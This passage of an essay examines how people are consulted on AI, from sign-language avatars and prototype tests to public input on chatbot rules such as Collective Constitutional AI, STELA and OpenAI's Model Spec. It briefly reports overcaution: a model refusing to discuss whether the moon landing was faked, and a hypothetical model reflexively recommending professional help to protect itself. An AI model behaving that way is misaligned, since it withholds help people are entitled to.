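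The method did help in a later study, in which 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. When they cared about something missing from the robot's list, the robot came significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted than one using a fixed β. When the list was adequate, there was no significant difference. But Bobu and colleagues stress that their method only limits the damage, because it cannot supply the missing goal. They also warn that a richer list makes it easier to find a wrong goal that fits. An earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), concludes that a robot should ideally identify what is missing and add it.

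A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had, and *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses the effects of this mistake. An official reading Arnstein's playground surveys could make the same mistake by assuming the housewives had considered health insurance, and would then conclude that they valued playgrounds more. The 2021 paper finds that some mistakes of this kind are neither helpful nor harmful on average.

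Unlike people pushing a robot's arm, people answering a survey can say that the list is wrong. The developer has to leave room for that answer and take it seriously. Much like a low β, a high share of "Other" answers, as in the global survey *Nothing about us without us*, suggests that the list is wrong. A developer who drops those answers before calculating the percentages loses the best evidence that the question needs changing.

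### Changing course costs more

Even if signers add a better option later, the developer may have good reasons not to switch. This is true even of a developer that counts every gain to signers as its own. Suppose moving from the avatar to sign dictation gains 6. If switching costs 1, the move is worth 5 overall and the developer makes it. If switching costs 7, the move is worth −1 and the developer keeps the avatar, although signers' opinions are the same in both cases.

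Most developers are less generous. A company that gives signers' gains half the weight of its own costs will count the gain as 3 and refuse to switch once the cost exceeds 3. Asking earlier helps with both kinds of developer, but the company also needs outside pressure, such as a customer or regulator who gives signers' interests more weight.

Switching plans requires new recordings, new contracts, and awkward conversations with whoever paid for the original plan. The money already spent should not affect the decision, because the developer can't recover it either way. A team that moved from avatars to dictation would need recordings of many people signing to phones, and footage of a few television interpreters would not be a good substitute. If the team had also spent a year choosing models by their scores on an unsuitable benchmark, it might have to repeat that work.

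Software engineers have long believed that delay makes problems much more expensive to fix. Hickman, Hagerty and Powell repeat a classic estimate that a fault can cost up to 100 times as much to correct after release as during design, though they note that the figure varies. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They found that fixing a problem in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort.

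Their result is a good reason not to use the 100-fold figure as a general rule. But correcting a fault usually leaves a program's purpose alone, while replacing an avatar with a dictation tool changes what the team needs to build, so the study does not show how much work a change of purpose takes. The amount of work also depends on the kind of change. SignON could drop its plan for emergency announcements late in the project because giving up a use takes little work, but adding a use that needs different data would have been much harder.

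Late consultation is better at stopping a plan than at producing an alternative. For example, it may stop a hospital from using a signing avatar in its emergency department without bringing Deaf patients any closer to the service they wanted there.

### Developers hear objections as advice on details

Tohidi and colleagues expected people who saw several heating controls to suggest more improvements. They did not find this, and concluded that a usability test is a way "to identify problems, not provide solutions". If a signer can't find the button that starts the translation, a test will show it. But she is unlikely to suggest a better booking service for interpreters during the test, because nobody has asked her to think about one.

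Even when a participant raises a larger objection, the person who hears it may be unable to act on it. An animator can fix an avatar's eyebrows but has no authority to hire a deaf newsreader. If two viewers mention the eyebrows and ten ask for the newsreader, the team may, without any bad faith, improve only the eyebrows and truthfully report that it listened to Deaf viewers.

Delgado and colleagues found that projects often relied on user experience specialists to talk to participants and pass on what they learned to engineers. One researcher interviewed for the study recalled, "I hardly got to talk to them at all." A specialist whose job is to improve the interface may turn a complaint about the whole system into a request for a clearer screen.

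The way a question is asked can also hide an objection. Hickman, Hagerty and Powell describe a supplier that asked Deaf users to judge its avatar's appearance separately from how well they understood its signing. They argue that this misread BSL, in which form and meaning are inseparable. They are right about the face, because facial expressions carry grammar. A supplier could reasonably ask separately about the avatar's hair or clothes, once it had asked signers which features affect the meaning. Hickman, Hagerty and Powell propose instead that Deaf linguists help write the specification, Deaf experts design the test and Deaf researchers analyse the results.

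Step-by-step feedback can also lead designers to a "local" optimum, a design that no small change would improve, and blind them to better alternatives elsewhere (Dow, 2010). In the invented example, years of good advice might raise the value of the glove from 1 to 3. Each round of consultation would have improved the glove, but signers would still be 5 worse off than with dictation.

### People who expect to be ignored stop answering

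An evening at a consultation costs a signer time, and she may wonder whether it will change anything. Let p be the chance that her answer changes the outcome, b the value of that change to her, and c the cost of the evening. If influence is her only reason for going, she should go when:

p × b > c

If she values the change at 6 and her evening at 0.3, she should go only if the chance that going will bring about the change is above 5%. After several project teams have thanked her and carried on as planned, she may think the chance is much lower. People also attend because they enjoy the company, feel a duty to others or need the payment, so attendance doesn't prove that they expect to have any influence.

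If critics are the ones being ignored, they are likely to leave first. Suppose ten signers rate a product from 1 to 5. Five give it 4 and five give it 1, for an average of 2.5. If four of the dissatisfied signers don't return for the next round, the average rises to 3.5, even though the product is the same and nobody's opinion of it has changed. The developer could easily mistake the higher average for progress.

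There is less evidence for this problem than for the other three. Hickman, Hagerty and Powell predict that poor systems will damage Deaf people's trust in public bodies, and that few people may then adopt even improved tools, or that people may actively resist them. In remarks quoted in About Access' *Call for Deaf-led approach to sign language AI procurement*, they add that people who need support "may disengage from public services altogether". These are forecasts, and they are more about whether people will use services than whether they will take part in consultations. The closest cases are the "co-creation fatigue" that De Meulder and colleagues described and Lance Forshay's initial reluctance to deal with SignAloud. Nobody appears to have followed a group of signers over several consultations to find out who drops out and why.

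People often have good reason to expect that they will be ignored. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) use the term "participation-washing" for involvement that exists only in appearance. They describe how some cities came to require workshops before approving building projects. These workshops could become a performance in which experts listened to residents' recommendations and then ignored them. A rule that requires only a meeting can have the same effect on AI projects.

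Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as consultation, which is usually short, from participation as work and participation as justice. People participate as workers when their photographs, clicks or labels help train a system, often without consent or pay. By that definition, the interpreters in German weather forecasts have participated in dozens of translation projects. Participation as justice means a long partnership in which both sides benefit. A company can therefore claim that thousands of signers "participated" in its product when it only collected their videos.

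Researchers disagree about whether a little participation is better than none. One of the people Delgado and colleagues interviewed said "participatory" could mean two hours of someone's time, and argued that this was still "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it exploits people or replaces more meaningful involvement. Two hours spent correcting an avatar's signs may well improve the avatar, but harm results when a public body treats those two hours as proof that Deaf people wanted it.

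### Can people judge something that does not exist?

All four problems seem to call for asking earlier, but early answers have a serious weakness because people don't yet know enough about the technology's effects. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to change, people know too little to justify changing it. By the time they know enough, in his words, "control has become costly and slow".

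A signer who has never used sign dictation can't say whether she would like it after a month. SignON's events without prototypes had the same problem. Asking about every option doesn't help if people badly misjudge one of them. In the invented example, suppose signers correctly value everything except the glove, which they imagine will be worth 9. A developer who asks about all four options and builds the favourite will make a glove that is actually worth 1. Signers lose 7, more than the 6 they lose with the late survey.

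People's values can also change. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues about an AI system for allocating resources. Some participants first wanted resources near their own homes, but as they compared pairs of cases, they started to consider poverty and income, and by the end many had different priorities. The researcher compared modelling these values to "trying to hit a moving target". A developer who started building from the first answers would have followed priorities that many participants no longer held.

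Several scholars have questioned how firmly Collingridge's dilemma holds. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and notes that Collingridge himself criticised it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues instead that the tension between knowledge and control is deeper than he described.

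Collingridge proposed ways to handle the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in their 2018 review of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect his answers to it. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open, proceed in small steps and prefer technologies with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistake. This advice addresses the switching cost. If a developer can keep it at 1 instead of letting it rise to 7, late knowledge is still useful.

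### Ask early, ask again, and be able to stop

A developer can reasonably respond to Collingridge by asking people about aims early on and about prototypes later. At both stages, those people should be able to stop the project.

People know a lot about their aims before any device exists. Flemish viewers knew without a prototype that they wanted programmes presented by deaf people, and the deaf inventors of the text telephone knew that they wanted to make their own calls. People are much less reliable at predicting how well a device will work or whether they will still use it next year.

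Researchers can get some of that information before the technology is ready. In a "Wizard of Oz" test, a hidden person does the job that software would eventually do. *Sign Language Recognition, Generation, and Translation* (2019) recommends such tests to learn how Deaf users react to an interface, and suggests that the results could set engineers' priorities.

Tran, DeVries and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Sign Language-Based versus Touch-Based Input for Deaf Users*, ran a test of this kind with 23 deaf people in a simulated smart home. Participants gave commands by signing, by tapping on Amazon's Alexa device and by using phone apps. When they signed, a hidden interpreter watched through a camera and spoke each command to Alexa. Participants used an average of 47 signs and 10 fingerspelled words each. The group used 246 different signs, which gives an engineer a realistic first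 vocabulary for a system that recognizes signed commands.

*Sign Language-Based versus Touch-Based Input for Deaf Users with Interactive Personal Assistants* (2024) describes a test in a simulated kitchen, where a human interpreter stood in for sign-recognition software and relayed commands to Alexa. Because an interpreter would normally make a much better assistant than software, this one had to translate literally, stay silent if the participant left out the sign that wakes the device, and not repeat a command when Alexa failed to respond. Deaf researchers watched throughout in case the interpreter started helping. Some participants had trouble signing or remembering the wake word, and designers of a real product could now fix that problem before writing any recognition software.

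The test partly answers Collingridge's objection, because people tried a signing assistant before anyone could build a good one. It can't show what errors real software would make or how people would feel after months of use. It also started from the idea of a home assistant, so it doesn't replace the earlier question about aims.

Asking signers again is worth much less if nobody can act on their answer. Suppose a new system is equally likely to benefit signers by 8 units or harm them by 4, and they can't tell in advance which it will do. A prototype test reveals which, but subtracts 1 unit from the outcome.

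| What the developer does | Average value to signers, less the cost of the test |
|---|---|
| Releases the system without a test | 2 |
| Tests it, but releases it whatever the result | 1 |
| Tests it, and stops if it would do harm | 3 |

The second row is the worst because the project pays for information and then ignores it. In this example, the test is valuable only because the project might stop as a result. Real tests also lead to smaller improvements, so consultation can still be useful without a right to stop.

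Hickman, Hagerty and Powell want public bodies' procedures to require buyers to record, before consultation starts, which decisions Deaf people can influence or control, who has the final say, and how disagreements will be resolved. Buyers should also give Deaf people an explicit right to recommend against using AI at all, and explain their reasons if they reject that advice. They also say that communities must have "genuine authority to halt or redirect" a purchase. A right to recommend is weaker than that, so a buyer who adopted the proposals would still have to decide whether Deaf representatives could stop the contract or only advise against it.

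Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge thought learning by trial and error required different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". They criticise him for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups would get any influence. A national Deaf association's veto would also bind signers who wanted a product it blocked. One compromise would be to let the association veto replacing interpreters with an app, but leave individuals free to install the app themselves.

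Keeping options open can conflict with signers' wish to control how recordings of them are used. A developer could change direction more easily if it recorded signing once and used the recordings for a dictionary, a dictation tool or an avatar, whichever turned out best. But the European Union of the Deaf wants developers to ask signers again before using a recording for a new purpose. This slows developers down, but the delay is justified because someone who agreed to help with a dictionary has not agreed to let their signing be used for an avatar.

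Nobody has properly tested the whole sequence. EASIER showed people prototypes twice but had no plan to stop if they didn't want the app. Google has not said that its advisers have the right to refuse a release. None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed involved participants early on in discussing how they should take part. The researchers they interviewed blamed short timetables, limited funding and managers' targets, and one felt "a little jaded" about whether companies would ever change course because of what participants said.

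Funders could remove some of these obstacles by paying for the work in stages. A small first grant would cover interpreters and participants' time while they discussed aims, before anyone had chosen a device. The funder would release money for a prototype only if the participants supported the plan, and the rest only after they had tried the prototype. A team that lost its funding at the second stage would have to abandon far less work than one that learned of participants' objections in its final year.

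## How do AI developers gather people's values now?

Companies that make chatbots have also begun to ask people what they want, usually after deciding to make a chatbot. The companies ask how it should behave, such as whether it should take sides in a political argument or what it should tell someone who is grieving.

### How values get into a language model

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing and picks up many of the attitudes in it. Developers then adjust its behaviour in two main ways, which they often combine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and say which they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second model that gives each answer a score, r. A common version assumes:

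P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons, and the developer trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Developers can also write the values down in a specification or "constitution". In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, a model compares answers using written principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These comparisons replace many of the human ratings.

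Somebody still has to decide what makes one answer better than another. *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, traces the usual criteria (helpful, honest and harmless) to a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers. The researchers chose these words for being "simple and memorable" and because the words seemed to cover most of what they wanted from an AI system. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the list with small changes. *Desired behaviors* calls the justification circular, because the developers defended the criteria by saying they matched what the developers wanted.

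A written constitution at least lets outsiders read what the developer wants. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier to understand and debate than thousands of separate choices by paid raters. A constitution also lets developers ask the public to write some of the principles.

### Rules from the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this in 2023. They recruited 1,002 adults to represent the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, after a pilot without this filter had problems with its data.

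Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, to propose and vote on rules for training an AI chatbot. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before proposing one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Together they cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They included these examples because people in earlier pilots without examples were often confused and made off-topic proposals. Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples affected the result much, because later voters had many other statements to consider.

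Moderation probably had more influence. The team removed duplicates and hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible statements, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution would not give the model a way to report a crime. That is true, but the person who proposed it wanted a different kind of product, and the exercise could not accommodate that request.

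To choose among the remaining statements, the team first used software to sort participants into groups that tended to vote alike. It found two, one about half the size of the other. For each statement s, the team then multiplied together the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

group-aware consensus(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 and fails, although about 86% of all participants support it. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. The method therefore favours statements that both groups like over those that divide them.

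*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection, but it protects only groups that the software can identify from their votes. A minority spread across both groups has no more protection than it would in an ordinary vote. For example, if disabled people made up 10% of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and enter the constitution.

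The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched that number to reduce the risk of training problems and make the two documents easier to compare. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

About half the concepts in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and it more often described good behaviour instead of listing things to avoid. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer, while the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real.

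| Test | Model with public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rating from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

Public input therefore caused no measurable loss of ability. Huang and colleagues also report a barely significant difference in harmlessness, but they label the score inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better. On a test that compares a model's opinions with those of Americans, the model with the public constitution was two to three percentage points less representative of every political group. This fits the public's input, because the representative sample that helped shape the model had asked for impartiality, and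 the model declined more often to give political opinions.

One of the public's principles favoured answers that are "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic's constitution had nothing so specific. The model with the public constitution also showed a comparatively large drop in disability bias, which Huang and colleagues think the emphasis on accessibility may explain. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research, so at least one idea from the exercise reached a product.

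### Rules from a conversation

A vote shows how many people support a rule but reveals little about why. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) chose discussion instead in *STELA*, a Google DeepMind study. They wanted to hear from historically marginalised groups, and argued that people understand their own preferences better after hearing other people's reasons.

Between December 2022 and March 2023, 44 people in the United States took part in eight online focus groups: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each participant rated sample chatbot conversations in advance, discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and rated them again.

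The researchers supplied the samples. They asked experts on hate speech for themes relevant to each community, then had one chatbot try to provoke another into offensive answers on those themes. From hundreds of results they chose a few borderline ones, partly to spare participants needless abuse and partly because plainly fine answers would leave little to discuss.

In one sample, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible, then that the user is "no longer considered underprivileged" after five years in industry. A participant worried that this answer might discourage someone from pursuing higher education. Someone commented that the chatbot should have admitted it could not judge eligibility and directed the user to someone who could.

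Two researchers turned comments like these into 38 rules. For example, when a participant said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. Outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

Bergman and colleagues then sorted these rules, and the rules that developers had written for three chatbots, into ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one. The largest contrasts were:

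| Category | Community rules | Claude | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |

The percentages come from small numbers, since the 21.3% is ten entries out of 47. But the people who voted on Polis, in a very different exercise, also wanted more impartiality than Anthropic's constitution specified. This agreement makes it less likely that either result was due only to the method used, at least for Americans.

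The omissions from the communities' rules are harder to interpret. None of the rules mentioned privacy or the long-term dangers of AI, which appear in some of the developers' rules. But the samples were about offensive speech towards particular groups, so participants had little reason to bring up either subject. Participants in the first of each community's two sessions did have some control over what the next group would discuss, because the moderator asked them what was missing from the themes and the researchers used their answers to choose samples for the second session.

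The study produced a set of rules but did not train a model to follow them. Its main value to a developer is the explanation behind each rule. For instance, African American participants discussed an answer that attributed low Black employment in technology to the "digital divide". One called it partly correct but said it left out how state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools". A rater who could only mark the answer as good or bad could not have conveyed this.

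### Do the answers on offer vary enough?

Ratings reach far more people than focus groups do, but raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether those answers vary as much as people's preferences do. Most of the team worked at Meta, which makes the Llama models.

Researchers surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. One was Llama's usual answer, and the researchers had prepared the other three to reflect different values. In most sets, the answers varied on one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones,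 and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

People in every country differed widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and nearly all the English answers fell at the secular and self-expressive ends of the scales. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores. Even that figure is generous, because it counts anyone who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each scale.

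Developers usually get several answers to compare by asking a model the same thing repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. In sets of four produced this way, an average of only 15% contained a traditional answer. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, the chance of at least one in four tries is:

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15

Raising the chance to 60% would take 23 tries, more answers than anyone would want to compare. Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by asking for all of them at once and telling the model to make them "represent diverse values". The models could produce traditional answers but seldom did so by default.

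This matters for training because a score learned from comparisons can reflect only differences that people had a chance to compare. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, but if all four answers are secular, the developer will learn only which secular answer they dislike least.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used four training methods to try to teach Llama models each end of the two scales. Models retrained on ordinary answers beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models retrained on deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn. It doesn't show how satisfied people would be with the retrained models, because another AI model chose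 the preferred answers and judged the results.

The team used the same approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators used some prepared requests and wrote others themselves, and they explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. They could not write their own answers, so someone who disliked all four answers still had to pick one. A developer who reads the explanations might find out why they disliked the answers.

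*Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes turning such explanations into a constitution by summarising them as possible principles and keeping those that best predict which answers people prefer. The method also collects general statements about values and selects the most "central" ones, those closest in meaning to the rest, as a rough substitute for consensus. This is efficient, but an unusual request is by definition far from the centre, so a lone signer who asked for answers in a sign language would probably not affect the result, however good their reason.

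### OpenAI compares its rules with public opinion

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first draft drew on the company's existing documents, research and experience. OpenAI later ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people because it wanted "much more broad public input", as it explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

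OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt, which involved about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person read between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four answers to each, and explained the rankings. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could write their explanations in their own language.

OpenAI chose the requests to cover subjects on which people might reasonably disagree. For each, it generated three answers meant to cover a realistic range of opinion and added a fourth from its GPT-4o model. This should have avoided some of the sameness Zhang and colleagues found, but OpenAI still decided which opinions were realistic. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer.

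OpenAI wanted participants' detailed reasoning about particular cases, so they did not read or comment on the Spec. Instead, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec and looked for disagreements. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The largest differences involved political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

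The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched participants' for reasons unrelated to the document. The Spec is also vague in places, and another model might interpret it differently.

OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways: software proposed amendments and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer to participants' choices, and a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The software missed this preference. But OpenAI does not expect human reading to work with far more participants.

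The company then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as impractical or contrary to its principles. It was less likely to change the Spec's highest-level rules, partly because participants judged each conversation separately, without considering what might happen when millions of people used the same system. For example, someone might see no harm in a single persuasive political message, while the company has to worry about mass manipulation.

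That is a sound reason not to turn every ranking into a rule, but OpenAI could have told participants about the wider risk and asked them again. It did not check its final proposals with them, and acknowledges that it may have misunderstood them. It also recognises that people may find a largely automated process hard to interpret and therefore less legitimate.

### What disabled people have found

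The teams behind these exercises say they balanced or selected participants by characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity, but they do not mention disability. Other researchers have asked disabled people directly about language models.

For *I wouldn't say offensive but...* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 focus groups with 56 disabled people. Participants asked a chatbot their own questions about disability, then discussed and annotated its answers. They rarely considered the answers blatantly offensive. More often they recognised subtle stereotypes that they knew from their own lives and the media, such as stories in which a disabled person exists to inspire others or waits for a non-disabled person to help. Many blamed the training data and recommended adding material that presents disability positively.

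A filter for insults would miss most of these problems. For example, a chatbot might write a story about a deaf girl who amazes her classmates by learning to speak. The story would contain no slurs, and a hearing rater might find it touching, but many Deaf readers would recognise the audism in it.

More recent models can often discuss ableism (prejudice against disabled people) but don't necessarily judge it well. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025) compared AI systems' ratings of 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people with disabled people's own ratings. The AI systems underestimated how toxic the comments were and rated ableism inconsistently. Participants found that the language models' explanations lacked nuance, made wrong assumptions and seemed judgemental.

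These findings are a reason to be cautious about the lower disability bias measured in the collective constitution experiment. The bias test gives a model a question with too little information to answer and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. A model can pass by saying that it doesn't know and still write condescending stories about disabled people. Asking disabled people to compare the experiment's two models would better test whether the accessibility principle helped them, but nobody has reported doing this.

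The two disability studies took place at the testing stage, after the models had been built. Still, participants in the 2023 study could type their own questions and so raise problems the researchers had not expected. STELA's participants mostly reacted to conversations that researchers had selected.

### Who wrote Claude's 2026 constitution?

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026, replacing a list of separate principles with a document of more than 80 pages that explains the company's reasoning. *Claude's new constitution* argues that a model needs to understand why its developers want something if it is to act well in situations they did not foresee. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude itself generates example conversations from it and ranks possible answers against it.

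*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a bare rule can go wrong. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, the model may learn that it should protect itself first. The document still keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where mistakes would be especially serious.

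Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Dozens of colleagues commented. In the acknowledgements, Anthropic also names 16 outsiders who gave detailed feedback, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, a Catholic bishop and a priest. Anthropic does not explain there what any of the 16 asked for or which suggestions it accepted.

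Several Claude models gave feedback too, and often wrote first drafts of passages. Anthropic wants Claude to agree with its values on reflection, because it thinks values that are merely imposed may fail under pressure. But earlier training had already shaped those models' opinions, so their approval is weak evidence that the values are good, and it can't replace the views of people who live with the results.

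Neither the constitution nor Anthropic's announcement mentions a public vote like the one in 2023. Such a vote may be harder to use with the new format, because a popular sentence is easier to add to a list of principles than to a long argument. Askell and colleagues also wrote mainly for Claude and say they preferred precision to accessibility, so members of the public would have to read a difficult document before they could comment.

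The company has continued to consult experts. Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?*, a discussion that began by June 2026, reported that Anthropic had spoken to theologians and ethicists while refining Claude's behaviour. In October, Ramesh (2026) reported in *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* that the company had also consulted a Hindu monk. One atheist reader told Scientific American that because religion is a personal choice, every human being has a right to take part. Scholars and clergy can bring centuries of moral thought to a draft, but they are not a sample of the people who use Claude.

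*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues more broadly that the constitution's answer to who decides is "Anthropic decides", and that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. But with a shorter document, Anthropic would still make the same decisions, and they would be harder to see. Publishing the reasoning gives critics something specific to dispute, even if it gives them no power over the result.

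### How much could participants change?

The exercises differ in when they happened and in what participants could do about the choices in front of them.

| Exercise | Stage | Could participants add options? | Power to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Data and design | Yes, new principles, subject to moderation | Votes determined a test model's principles; Anthropic decided what to use in its products |
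| STELA | Data and design | Yes, missing themes and better answers | Comments became published rules, which no developer had to adopt |
| Community Alignment | Data and design | Their own requests, but not their own answers | Choices became training data; developers decide how to use it |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Testing of existing models | Their own criteria, but not their own answers | OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt |
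| Gadiraju and colleagues' focus groups | Testing of an existing model | Their own questions to the chatbot | Recommendations to developers |
| Claude's 2026 constitution | Data and design | Selected experts could comment on drafts | Anthropic decided |

None of the exercises took place at the problem-framing stage. Participants could influence how a chatbot should answer, but not whether a company should build one or where to use it. Most participants were at the consultation level of Arnstein's ladder. The Polis voters came closest to real power because their votes determined most of a constitution, but only for an experimental model. Google's sign-language advisers had no stated right to stop a release, but even they helped write the report on its limits.

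Participants also had little control over the final wording. Huang's team merged and reworded statements after people had voted on them, and STELA's researchers asked experts, not the participants, to check the rules. Both teams had several people do this work independently and compare results. This reduces the influence of any one researcher, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that all of them made, which a participant reading the final version might notice.

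Letting people add options takes more work than giving them a fixed list. Somebody has to read more than a thousand statements, decide which ones mean the same thing and turn them into something a model can use. In STELA, 44 people produced hours of conversation for two researchers to analyse. Companies can process a million rankings automatically, so they are strongly tempted to collect those instead.

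Participants can have more power if they shape a model of their own. In *Community Models*, the Collective Intelligence Project describes a version of the 2023 process that any group can apply to an open-source model, which people outside the original company can modify. A Deaf association could use it to choose principles for its members' chatbot, without waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI to accept those principles. The association would still need money and technical help, and would start from a model that somebody else had trained.

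## Do the lessons apply to general-purpose AI?

A Deaf association that shaped its own chatbot would still start from a general-purpose model, which can attempt almost any task. The people such a model affects are much harder to identify and consult than the likely users of a signing avatar.

| | Sign-language tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Mostly signers and the people they talk to | Nearly everyone, including people who never use it |
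| Organisations to consult | National Deaf associations and their world federation | Many groups, none of which speaks for all users |
| Purpose | Usually one, such as translating ASL into English | No single purpose |
| Freedom to decline | Usually, unless an institution adopts the tool | Often little, if an employer or a government adopts the model |

Effects on non-users are easy to miss. If hearing parents ask a chatbot whether their deaf baby should learn to sign, the answer could affect whether the baby has full access to a language in her first years.

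Signers can't always decline a tool either. The European Accessibility Act requires broadcasters and other organisations to make their services accessible. De Meulder reports that people often cite this duty and a shortage of interpreters to justify avatars for live broadcasts, despite deaf people's preferences. A viewer who dislikes the avatar can turn it off, but may then have no signing at all.

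Sign-language tools and general-purpose assistants have also begun to merge. With SL2T, a signer can ask Gemini, Google's general assistant, a question in ASL. Google DeepMind describes a Deaf advisory committee for its sign-language work, but it doesn't describe a similar role for Deaf people in deciding how Gemini answers.

### Can developers consult everyone?

Developers can't ask everyone a general-purpose model affects, but they can learn a lot from a sample. If 1,000 people chosen at random split about evenly on a question, the result will usually be within about three percentage points of the whole population's view, whether that population is a million or a billion.

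Small groups are harder to reach through random sampling. If one person in 500 signs, a random sample of 1,000 people will include about two signers on average and has a 14% chance of including none. Developers can recruit extra people from small groups, but they first have to think of those groups.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest other ways to choose participants. Developers could select them the way organisers select members of citizens' assemblies, or let stakeholders elect representatives. People could also give their vote to someone they trust, who could pass it on. Someone else would have to speak for small children, such as the deaf baby whose parents asked the chatbot.

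A good sample doesn't help much if the question is too abstract. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng et al., 2024) gives the example of asking a high-school teacher whether it is more important for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. It contrasts this with asking her about an AI tutor for her own classroom. She knows her pupils and could foresee problems with the tutor, but her job gives her no special insight into how much respect matters in general.

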